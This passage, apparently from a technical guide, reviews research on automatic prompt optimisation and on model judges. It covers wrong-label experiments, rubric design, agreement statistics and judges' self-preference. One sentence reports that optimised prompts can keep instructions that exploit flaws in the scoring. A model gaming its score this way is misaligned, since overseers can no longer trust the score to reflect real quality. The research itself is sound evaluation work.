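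Other results also fit the gradient analogy poorly. The three-step method beat the one-step version only in unvalidated trials on Web of Lies, and on arithmetic the difference tended to favor the one-step version. Melcer and colleagues also ran 100 rounds on the same 30 training questions. Ordinary gradient descent would fit such a small set more and more closely, but accuracy on those questions stayed about the same after the first pass. When the labels were consistently wrong, the prompts didn't teach the model to give the wrong answers.

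Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps, keep the answer within the length limit, or avoid answering "unknown". It rarely uses what it could learn from any single question. A model can write most of that advice without knowing the right answers.

### A critic that was usefully wrong

In another variant, the optimiser used comments from a critic, a judge with its own prompt. A second loop compared the critic's verdicts with the correct answers and revised the critic's prompt. One type of critic labelled each output right or wrong, and another scored it from 0 to 100.

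Wrong labels again caused no significant loss. In unvalidated trials on Web of Lies, the scoring critic led to worse prompts than using the answers directly. In validated trials it seemed to lead to better ones, but the difference narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0079 against a required 0.00625).

Melcer and colleagues separately tested the eight sections of one very successful prompt from those validated trials. The improvement came from the section that told the model never to accept "unknown" too early, because the puzzles always have definite answers. That claim is false, since some people in the puzzles can't be classified. But such cases are uncommon and the model answers "unknown" far too often, so the instruction raised its accuracy.

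The rule came from an error in the critic's output, which repeatedly stated that all three people in one puzzle told the truth, although one of them couldn't be classified. Optimisers given the real answers usually produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches first, and the model often stopped early anyway.

### How much the null results can bear

A test that finds no significant loss may be too small to detect one. *Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Melcer and colleagues calculated it for a large effect, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations of accuracy between trials. For the wrong-label comparisons, power was 0.79 in unvalidated trials and 0.12 in validated ones. The validated comparisons would miss a large loss about seven times in eight, so they provide almost no evidence either way. The unvalidated results make a large loss on all three tasks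 very unlikely, but those trials could easily have missed a modest one.

The wrong labels also kept much of the information in the right ones. A wrong GPQA answer is still one of the listed options, and a wrong arithmetic result is a number close to the right one. In Web of Lies, a random answer will usually contain a definite "yes" or "no", which may be enough to show the optimiser that the model overuses "unknown". Removing the labels removes that hint, which could be why missing labels did harm only on that task. All three tasks have fixed answers, and the model knew from the start what answering a science question involves. The experiment therefore tests whether an optimiser needs the right answer to each case, which is a narrower question than whether it needs to know what counts as a good output.

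Melcer and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often do about as well when the worked examples in a prompt have random labels. On classification tasks, however, *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that mislabelling 10% of the examples with a similar class lowered scores by 1.8 points, and mislabelling half of them lowered scores by at least 10. Giving examples a wrong label also lowered scores by 13.1 points more than deleting them did. This is the reverse of the pattern on Web of Lies, where missing labels were the problem. The difference makes sense if Melcer and colleagues are right about general advice, because the target model sees the wrong label in a worked example but not in an optimiser's general advice.

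### Rules that the optimiser can't guess

Later experiments, mostly with newer models, changed the feedback but did not repeat the wrong-label test. The most informative, in *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), used several tasks whose rules were missing from the starting prompt. In one, the model had to sort customer messages into six queues that the company had named. In another, it had to write support replies that followed eight company policies, such as when to offer a $10 credit.

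Without feedback, the optimiser (GPT-4.1 mini) rewrote the prompt without being given any results, but the loop still scored each version and kept the best. In the other conditions, the optimiser was given four failures with the expected answer or grading rubric. Depending on the condition, it rewrote either the starting prompt each time or the best prompt so far. The table gives accuracy on held-out cases, averaged over ten runs.

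| Task | No feedback | Feedback, restarting each time | Feedback, building on the best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message routing | 0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Support replies | 5.6% | 29.4% | 98.1% |
| Naming data formats | 27.9% | 40.8% | 91.7% |
| Interpreting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ScoNe (reasoning about negation) | 89.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

Feedback added almost nothing on dates and ScoNe, much as Melcer and colleagues would expect. General advice could not supply the queue names needed for routing. A stronger optimiser, GPT-4.1, didn't help. Without feedback, it also scored 0% on routing, and it scored 6.2% on replies. When Yang and Shi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, the scores without feedback were 0% on routing and 4.4% on replies.

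One result comes close to directly testing explicit criteria. In some runs, a model first summarised all the failures for the optimiser, and most of its summaries for the reply task left out the grading rubric. Accuracy on that task was 51.9%, although the judge still used the rubric to score every prompt. After Yang and Shi changed the instructions so that the summaries kept the rubric, accuracy rose to 86.9%.

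Yang and Shi built these tasks by hiding rules, so the results show what happens when a model can't guess the criteria but not how common that is. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project in which education experts spent six months refining a codebook for labelling what tutors say. Without expert labels, two automatic optimisers, one of them SPO, produced codebooks that worked worse than the experts' first draft. A model given the experts' labels for some disputed cases, along with their reasons, wrote a codebook that reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the experts' own final version.

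Optimisers respond to feedback even when it contains nothing that the model couldn't guess. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) had a model rate how closely each revision followed the feedback, and the average ratings were around 8 out of 10. Yet in six of their ten settings, no revision beat the starting prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that long optimised prompts often contain instructions with no effect on the score. When a model removed these, the instructions that exploited flaws in the scoring remained, so the optimiser had learned something specific from the score.

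The benefit of more detailed feedback varies widely. *MoMHa* (2026) tested a system that makes several model calls per task and reports 57.0% accuracy when the optimiser saw full records of each run, against 41.0% when it saw only scores, probably because the records showed which call had failed. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared real feedback with a placebo for models that write software tests, and found differences of half a point or less. The placebo still gave the models a rough idea of their progress, just as the wrong labels still showed what an answer looks like.

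### Proposing a prompt and selecting one

The optimiser can use success criteria to propose new prompts, and the loop can use them to select which prompt to keep. Most of the evidence from Melcer and colleagues concerns how prompts are proposed. In their main validated trials, wrong labels misled the optimiser, but correct labels still determined which prompt was kept.

They also corrupted the selection labels in an exploratory test. This lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic with the three-step method (p = 0.024), but that was the only significant result in twelve such comparisons. If wrong selection labels had no effect, twelve comparisons would still produce at least one p-value this low about a quarter of the time.

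Other experiments give better evidence for selecting prompts by correct answers. In PDO's geometry test, selecting with labelled examples found a much better prompt in the same pool than selecting by the judge's comparisons. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, had Qwen3.5-9B write prompts without seeing any cases. Checking each prompt on three labelled cases raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 3.1 points. With that check, these prompts gained 4.5 points over the starting prompt, compared with 3.6 for prompts written after seeing a random mix of cases. So good selection can make up for uninformed proposals on some tasks. Prompts written only from failures gained 8.0 points, but most of that gain came from one mathematics benchmark, and Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once.

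They also used questions from the broader GPQA set, where none of their nine strategies improved on the starting prompt. The bare request that helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet may help a newer model less, although Qwen3.5-9B is also much smaller and comes from a different company.

Selection can help by rejecting bad revisions or by giving the loop more candidates to choose from. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues found that validation with five candidates per round beat no validation, while validation with one candidate made no detectable difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra candidates. Darshan and Divekar found more need for rejection when optimising prompts for judges that score summaries. In one setting without validation, the judge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven steps. With validation, the correlations stayed roughly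 level.

Selecting prompts by score doesn't help when every proposed prompt fails. In the routing task without feedback, all the prompts scored zero, so scoring them against the correct labels couldn't identify a better one. Even with correct scores, an optimizer can misdiagnose why a prompt fails. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that GEPA, starting from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%.

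A criterion can also be stated as a description instead of through labels. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, gave a GPT-5 judge a short description of what counts as correct and had it compare outputs without labelled training examples. On six of nine reasoning tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as those from labelled runs. The method normally uses a validation set, where one exists, to pick its final prompt, so labels may still have influenced that choice.

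The claim that a loop needs explicit criteria therefore holds best where a capable model couldn't infer them. The retailer's optimiser could probably infer that a summary should state what the customer wants, but not that it has a 40-word limit. Unless the meta-prompt or the feedback includes that limit, the optimiser would find a suitable prompt only by luck. The judge needs the limit too, or the loop may discard that prompt in favour of one that produces longer summaries.

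## Explicit criteria tested against human judgment

The 40-word limit is easy for the retailer to specify for its judge. Other criteria are harder to identify, because the clerks may not know what they want from a summary until they have read some bad ones. The judge may also interpret a written criterion differently from the clerk who wrote it. Researchers have studied both problems by comparing written criteria with people's grades.

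### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who already built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for one prompt, an instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

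The participants used EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues had built. It has GPT-4 suggest criteria and write several candidate checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output in which even one extracted name was not a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the names were proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with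 earlier marks.

The same words could also mean different things to different people. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to ignore Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the "#". EvalGen gave both participants the same code, which looked for the "#" character, so it matched only the second participant's grades. More grading didn't help, because all the candidate checks used the same interpretation of the criterion.

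Nine volunteers on one short task can't show how common criteria drift is, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would have, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. If that's right, a prompt-improving loop is especially prone to criteria drift, since it changes the prompt every round.

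Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) saw similar revisions in *iRULER* when they had six people write a rubric and immediately use it to grade a text. On average, the participants revised and reapplied their rubrics about twice before they were satisfied. One noticed that the organisation criterion was also measuring grammar and decided to limit it to structure. The education experts in the project described by He and colleagues kept refining their codebook for six months.

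A model can write a useful first draft of the criteria. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions, although most deleted some and added one or two of their own. To measure what this human editing adds, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while EvalGen's four checks caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three checks instead of five. The test favoured EvalGen somewhat, because the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs.

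### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for first

Both companies tell developers to define success before improving a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* lists three prerequisites: clearly defined success criteria, a way to test against them, and a first draft of the prompt. Anthropic also says the criteria should be achievable with current models and relevant to the application's purpose.

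For a prompt that classifies the mood of social media posts, Anthropic contrasts the criterion "The model should classify sentiments well" with numerical targets. These include an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of at least 0.85 on 10,000 posts set aside for testing, and a requirement that 90% of errors cause only inconvenience and not be "egregious". A footnote adds that a real project would also have to define "inconvenience" and "egregious". A number can make a criterion look more settled than it is, because someone still has to decide which errors belong in each group.

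OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* starts with the objective, then the test data, then the metrics. In its example, a prompt that summarises transcripts must meet two targets on 1,000 held-out transcripts: a minimum overlap in wording with reference summaries, and a coherence score of at least 80% from a model judge. The meaning of the second target depends on how the judge assesses coherence, so OpenAI tells developers to calibrate automated scores against human ones, and to give graders example outputs at different score levels as well as descriptions of those levels.

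OpenAI built a similar requirement into the prompt optimizer in its developer dashboard, which rewrites a prompt using a dataset of outputs. According to OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* guide, the dataset needs at least three rows, each with a human annotation or a grader's result. OpenAI recommends good/bad ratings with detailed critiques. According to a notice in the guide, OpenAI planned to close the related Evals platform on 30 November 2026.

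Criteria drift makes it hard to follow this advice in strict order, since a team can't fully define success before it sees any outputs. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) allows for this by recommending that people who know the work review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version, sort the errors into types, and keep adding types as they appear. It also warns that a rubric can give too much weight to superficial items. OpenAI says it has seen this framework work in many situations, but it doesn't report a controlled comparison that would show how much the advice improves a prompt.

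### Where two judges can still split

Suppose the retailer's clerks follow this advice and read fifty summaries that passed all four checks. Some summaries still leave them unprepared, so the clerks ask for another criterion: "The summary should show how urgent the complaint is." This doesn't define urgency, so a judge would have to use its own standard. Microsoft (2026) describes the same problem with judges of code. If the criterion is that the code "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a set of programming tools), a judge that only partly understands the tools may pass code that doesn't work.

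The retailer therefore replaces the urgency criterion with items that a judge can check against the complaint:

- If the customer has contacted the company before and had no reply, the summary says so.
- If the customer sets a deadline, the summary gives it.
- If the customer reports a danger, the summary mentions it in the first sentence.

The kettle summary now also fails for leaving out the two unanswered emails.

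Judges can still disagree about other complaints. Suppose a customer emailed last week and received only an automatic acknowledgement. One judge decides that she had no reply, so the summary must mention the email. Another counts the acknowledgement as a reply and passes a summary that leaves the email out. Similarly, if a customer writes that his kettle leaked near the plug but doesn't call this dangerous, judges may disagree about whether he reported a danger.

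The retailer could add that automatic acknowledgements don't count as replies, or that they do, perhaps because they tell the customer when to expect an answer. Either addition would make the two judges agree, but only one matches what the clerks need. A model asked to clarify the criterion wouldn't have the information to choose between them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 summaries. Even if each chose which 90 to pass at random, they would agree on about 82 of the summaries (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

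*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the amount by which two raters beat chance, divided by the most by which they could have beaten it:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If the clerk and the judge agree on 88 of the 100 summaries, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For numerical scores, a common variant called quadratic weighted kappa penalises large gaps more heavily, so on a five-point scale a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

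The correction for chance matters for general claims about judges. OpenAI says strong judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. When judges pick the better of two outputs, chance agreement is about 50%, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. For the retailer's summaries, where nine in ten pass, 82% agreement would correspond to a kappa of zero.

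*Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for any number of raters, and it can handle missing scores and different kinds of scale. It compares how much the raters differ on the same output with how much they would differ if someone shuffled all their scores among the outputs:

*α* = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement after shuffling. With an alpha of 0.6, the raters disagree 40% as much as they would if their scores were shuffled. By convention, researchers call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial. They also conventionally treat an alpha above 0.80 as reliable.

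Both statistics measure only agreement among raters. If five judges all count automatic acknowledgements as replies, their alpha can be 1 even if every clerk disagrees with them.

### A judge that uses the graders' own rubric

Bai and colleagues tested whether giving a model judge a rubric brings its scores closer to human graders' scores. Their system helps people revise essays and uses GPT-4.1 to score the drafts. One version of the judge received a rubric covering content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, with a description of each score level. The other gave a single score out of 100 without a rubric. Two experienced English tutors scored 96 of the revised essays without knowing which kind of feedback the writers had received.

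The rubric version agreed better with the tutors. Its quadratic weighted kappa for the total score was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), compared with 0.76 (0.67 to 0.81) for the version without a rubric. Bai and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference, but the intervals barely overlap, so the advantage is probably real.

The tutors and the judge used the same rubric, so the result shows that a judge's grades come closer to people's when it follows the rubric they use. It doesn't show that the rubric captures what a reader would call a good essay, because no one graded the essays without it. The result is still encouraging for the retailer. If the clerks already grade by a list, the judge should have the same list.

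Agreement was lower on the individual criteria, from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. Some of the judge's errors on single criteria probably cancel out in the total. An optimiser that uses the separate scores to decide what to fix would have less reliable information than the 0.88 suggests.

In another test, the judge scored each of 640 student essays five times. The five totals were highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.95, but their average had a kappa of only 0.68 with the expert scores. Repeating the same judge can show that it is consistent, but can't reveal where it still disagrees with experts.

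### Which edits to a rubric help

If a rubric helps, a more detailed one might help more. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several rubric changes with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. They measured the judges' agreement with humans using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters order every pair of outputs the same way, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

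GPT-4o did best at grading student essays when it was given more context and three scored examples, and graded each criterion in a separate request. Compared with grading all the criteria in one request, this raised agreement on every criterion, but by very different amounts. Tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554 for word choice on one essay question, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 for content on another. Llama gained mainly from the separate requests, and adding the examples and context then lowered its agreement on three of the five criteria for one essay question.

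The other task was to judge how well a model's output followed an instruction. Human experts had scored each output from 1 to 5 overall and answered a list of yes/no questions about it. Huynh and colleagues compared the judge's overall scores and yes/no answers with those of the experts.

| How the judge graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
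| Yes/no questions, all in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes/no questions, one request each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions, one request each, with examples and context | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The judges gave far too many yes answers when all the questions were in one request. Asking each question separately removed much of this excess, but neither judge's yes/no answers matched the experts as well as its overall scores did. This comparison is less exact than the one between single and separate requests, because yes/no answers and overall scores are checked against different human grades. It is still evidence against the assumption that breaking a criterion into yes/no questions always brings a judge closer to human judgment.

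Examples seem to help most when they match the case being graded. The essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded and were scored with the same rubric. In the instruction-following task, each instruction had its own list of questions, so an example from another instruction did little to help the judge apply the current list. The retailer's checks are the same for every complaint, which makes its task more like the essay grading. The retailer could send each check to the judge separately and attach a few summaries that the clerks have already graded.

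Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, studied much longer outputs. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, and AI research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity wrote reports answering the requests. The researchers measured agreement between the judge and the human experts with macro F1. The F1 score for the verdict "satisfied" is high if the judge gives that verdict in most of the cases where the experts did and in few others. Macro F1 averages the scores for each possible verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

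Adding a few short examples to each criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised agreement slightly. For reports by Google's agent, macro F1 rose from 0.733 to 0.760. When a model then expanded and rephrased the criteria, the score fell to 0.564, and the results for the other two agents were similar. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two verdicts were equally common. Sharma and colleagues think the longer wording changed what the criteria meant or which parts stood out.

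They also found that agreement was about 20 points higher when the judge chose between two verdicts than when it could also answer "partially satisfied". They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. But a third option also makes chance agreement less likely, which probably explains part of the gap. Guessing among three equally common verdicts would score only about 0.33.

### Using disagreement to find unclear criteria

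The experiments with added examples and expanded wording compare different kinds of edit. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used one kind of edit and varied which parts of the rubric received it. They tested whether a model could find and repair unclear criteria without human labels, by treating disagreement among several judges as a sign that a criterion's wording may be unclear.

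Their procedure worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into smaller clauses. For medical conversations, which already had 34 separate criteria, it used those unchanged.
2. Five judges marked each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a development set, and gave a short reason.
3. A program ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. It selected the most contested ones, up to five and never more than half of the clauses in a rubric.
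4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the outputs that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. It added examples if the development set contained outputs that all five judges had passed and outputs that all five had failed.

The procedure also included a step for moving simple checks into code, but the editor found no clause that suited the four available checkers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about that step.

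Adding examples or context often raises agreement, so an improvement after such edits might have nothing to do with choosing contested clauses. Han and Kim therefore created a control version of each rubric. The same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. Each version had 23 edited clauses in total.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded outputs from three collections that already had human ratings. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. HealthBench contains medical conversations with physicians' verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. USR Topical-Chat contains chat replies that people rated for six qualities, such as how natural or engaging they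 were. The experiment took 129,770 judge requests, including those for the other versions of the rubrics.

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation. They counted a rise in inter-judge agreement as an effect only if alpha increased by at least 0.05 and the confidence interval excluded zero. They used human labels only to evaluate the results, not to choose or edit clauses.

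| Collection and measure | Original rubric | Contested clauses edited | Random clauses edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval, inter-judge alpha | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, human agreement (Kendall's tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, inter-judge alpha | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, human agreement (macro F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, inter-judge alpha | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
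| USR, human agreement (rank correlation) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, editing the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The judges' disagreement fell from 42% to 35% of what shuffled scores would produce. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control rubric, so the choice of clauses mattered. The judges' disagreements had revealed clauses that they read differently.

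On the one collection where the procedure achieved its immediate aim, the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably improve. The estimated change in tau was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Han and Kim didn't test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so they can't rule out a small change, but the interval makes a gain large enough to matter in practice unlikely.

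On the other two collections, neither inter-judge nor human agreement met the planned standard for an effect. HealthBench was a weak test of the procedure because its edits covered only 5 of the 34 criteria and affected 15% of the cases, and none of the edited criteria received examples. On all three collections, human agreement was slightly lower after the contested edits than after the random ones, but every confidence interval included zero. This is a reason for caution about the procedure, but it isn't good evidence that clarifying contested clauses does harm.

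Han and Kim attribute this to the editor's inability to know how the human raters had read an unclear clause. The editor could choose one reading and get the judges to agree on it, even if the raters had used another. The retailer had the same problem with automatic acknowledgements. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, for example by giving the editor a few human labels to see whether human agreement rose.

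The result might also differ with a more varied panel of judges or a different editor. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, so its rewrites may have suited those judges in particular. On SummEval's original rubric, the Claude judges already agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did.

When the editor rewrote the whole original rubric once, without seeing any disagreements, human agreement changed by less than 0.01 on every collection. This differs sharply from the losses that Sharma and colleagues found. Han and Kim had told their editor not to add new concepts, while the earlier rewriting added qualifiers and examples. The losses may therefore come from what a model adds to a criterion rather than from the rewording itself.

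### Explanations that don't match the verdict

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to have a judge reason before it gives a score. The official HealthBench grader, which Han and Kim included for comparison, gives an explanation before its verdict. Yet it agreed least with human judgments of all the versions tested on HealthBench, with a macro F1 of 0.619, compared with 0.681 for the original rubric in Han and Kim's own format. The difference was clear (paired 95% confidence interval −0.088 to −0.035), but they had not planned this test in advance.

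The judges may not have explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, even though they were instructed to. Han and Kim print two Claude Haiku 4.5 responses from a preliminary check, and both give the verdict first. A model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have helped to produce it. If the judges usually answered this way, the low score is weak evidence against explaining first.

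One of those responses also shows that a clearly worded criterion can still lead to a wrong verdict. The criterion required a medical assistant not to ask the user any follow-up questions, but the response consisted entirely of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but recorded that it met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so Han and Kim couldn't tell whether it had made the same mistake.

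The retailer's third check has a similar weakness. It passes a summary that "contains no fact that is absent from the complaint", so a judge could find an invented fact and mistakenly answer Yes. "Every fact in the summary appears in the complaint" sets the same condition and makes that mistake less likely. Asking for a reason would also help the retailer notice when the verdict and the explanation conflict.

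### What the clerks still have to decide

Explicit criteria make a judge's work easier to inspect. If the judge fails a summary for leaving out the customer's deadline, a clerk can look for the deadline in the complaint and correct the judge if it is wrong. A bare score of 3 out of 5 doesn't give the clerk a specific claim to check. Explicit criteria can also make verdicts more consistent, as the edits to contested clauses did on SummEval. But inspectable criteria and consistent verdicts don't show that the criteria are right, or that the judge interprets them as the clerks do. Nor does a written rubric guarantee fairness. Later experiments show that judges can favour their own outputs even on yes/no checks.

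Those questions need human labels, although not for every output. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. The retailer could have several judges grade a batch of summaries and show the clerks the ones on which the judges disagreed. It should also show the clerks some on which the judges agreed, in case the judges share a mistake.

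Human labels also have limits. In the instruction-following task, Huynh and colleagues found that a judge's overall scores matched people significantly better when all three human experts had agreed. If the clerks disagree, the retailer has to settle its policy before it can fairly call the judge wrong. The clerks may also need to regrade earlier summaries if their criteria change while they are grading.

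Anthropic advises developers to avoid human grading where possible because it is slow and expensive, so the retailer may check its judge on only a small sample. This would give a rough estimate of how often the judge agrees with the clerks. If the judge matches the clerks on 45 of 50 randomly chosen summaries, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If only five of the 50 were bad, the sample would also give little information about how well the judge catches bad summaries. The retailer would do better to add summaries that the clerks marked as failing and to report the judge's errors on good and bad summaries separately.

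Checking the judge against human labels once may not be enough. A production project described later went through six rounds of calibrating its judge. OpenAI recommends that experts keep auditing model graders after a system launches. A prompt-improving loop needs repeated checks even before launch, because each new prompt can produce kinds of summary the clerks have never graded. The clerks should therefore label some of the latest round's outputs, including those the judge scored highest.

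## Self-preference measured against human and third-party ratings

A judge that matches the clerks on 45 of 50 summaries still gets five wrong. Those errors only add noise if they fall evenly on every model's outputs, but they distort any comparison between models if the judge mostly errs in favour of its own. To tell which is happening, researchers need an independent rating of each output. Most have used ratings from people or other models, and errors in those ratings can themselves look like self-preference.

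### The first figures

The claim that model judges favour their own answers became prominent with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. The paper compared six chatbots' win rates under model judges and human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

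Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine whether the judges had a self-preference bias, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models. They added that a controlled experiment was difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later papers still often cite the work as a report of the bias.

### Do models recognise their own summaries?

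Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether a model prefers its own text because it recognises it, where recognising means only being able to pick that text out. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 articles from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, two news collections that also contain human-written summaries.

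In the main test, a model received an article and two unlabeled summaries of it, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. In response to one prompt, the model chose the summary it had written, and in response to a separate prompt, it chose the better one. The score was the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 meant no recognition or no preference. In a second test, the model saw one summary at a time, answered yes or no to whether it had written it, and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

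GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The other two models also did better than chance overall, although Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. In the paired test, all three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. When rating single summaries, Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from all sources.

No one rated the summaries independently, so the models' own summaries may simply have been better. Panickssery and colleagues partly addressed this by adding GPT-4's preference for its own summaries to GPT-3.5's preference for its own. The totals would be 1 if the two models agreed about quality, but they were above 1, so for some articles each model preferred its own summary, which quality alone can't explain. However, the preferences were often unstable. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, GPT-4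 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the models further and changed their weights. They used 500 articles to train the models to identify their own summaries and kept the other 500 for testing. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the differently trained versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. The pattern also held when the researchers trained the models on one news collection and tested them on the other.

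A correlation like this doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had simply improved the summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred those from the untrained versions. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. This is consistent with recognition causing preference, but also with a common cause, such as greater sensitivity to style, raising both. The researchers describe their results as evidence for the causal claim rather than full validation of it.

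### Preference for predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because it prefers text that it finds easy to predict. This is the explanation proposed by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their measure of predictability is *perplexity*. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the perplexity of a text with *N* tokens is

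PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. If a two-token text had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. It doesn't mean better text, since, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out, a model can be confident in complete nonsense.

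Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the judge, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. All six gave their own answers lower perplexity on average.

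The six models didn't include GPT-4, which had the largest measured self-preference, because its perplexity values were unavailable. The researchers added newer Llama models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers, so this test couldn't link the preference for predictable text to self-preference.

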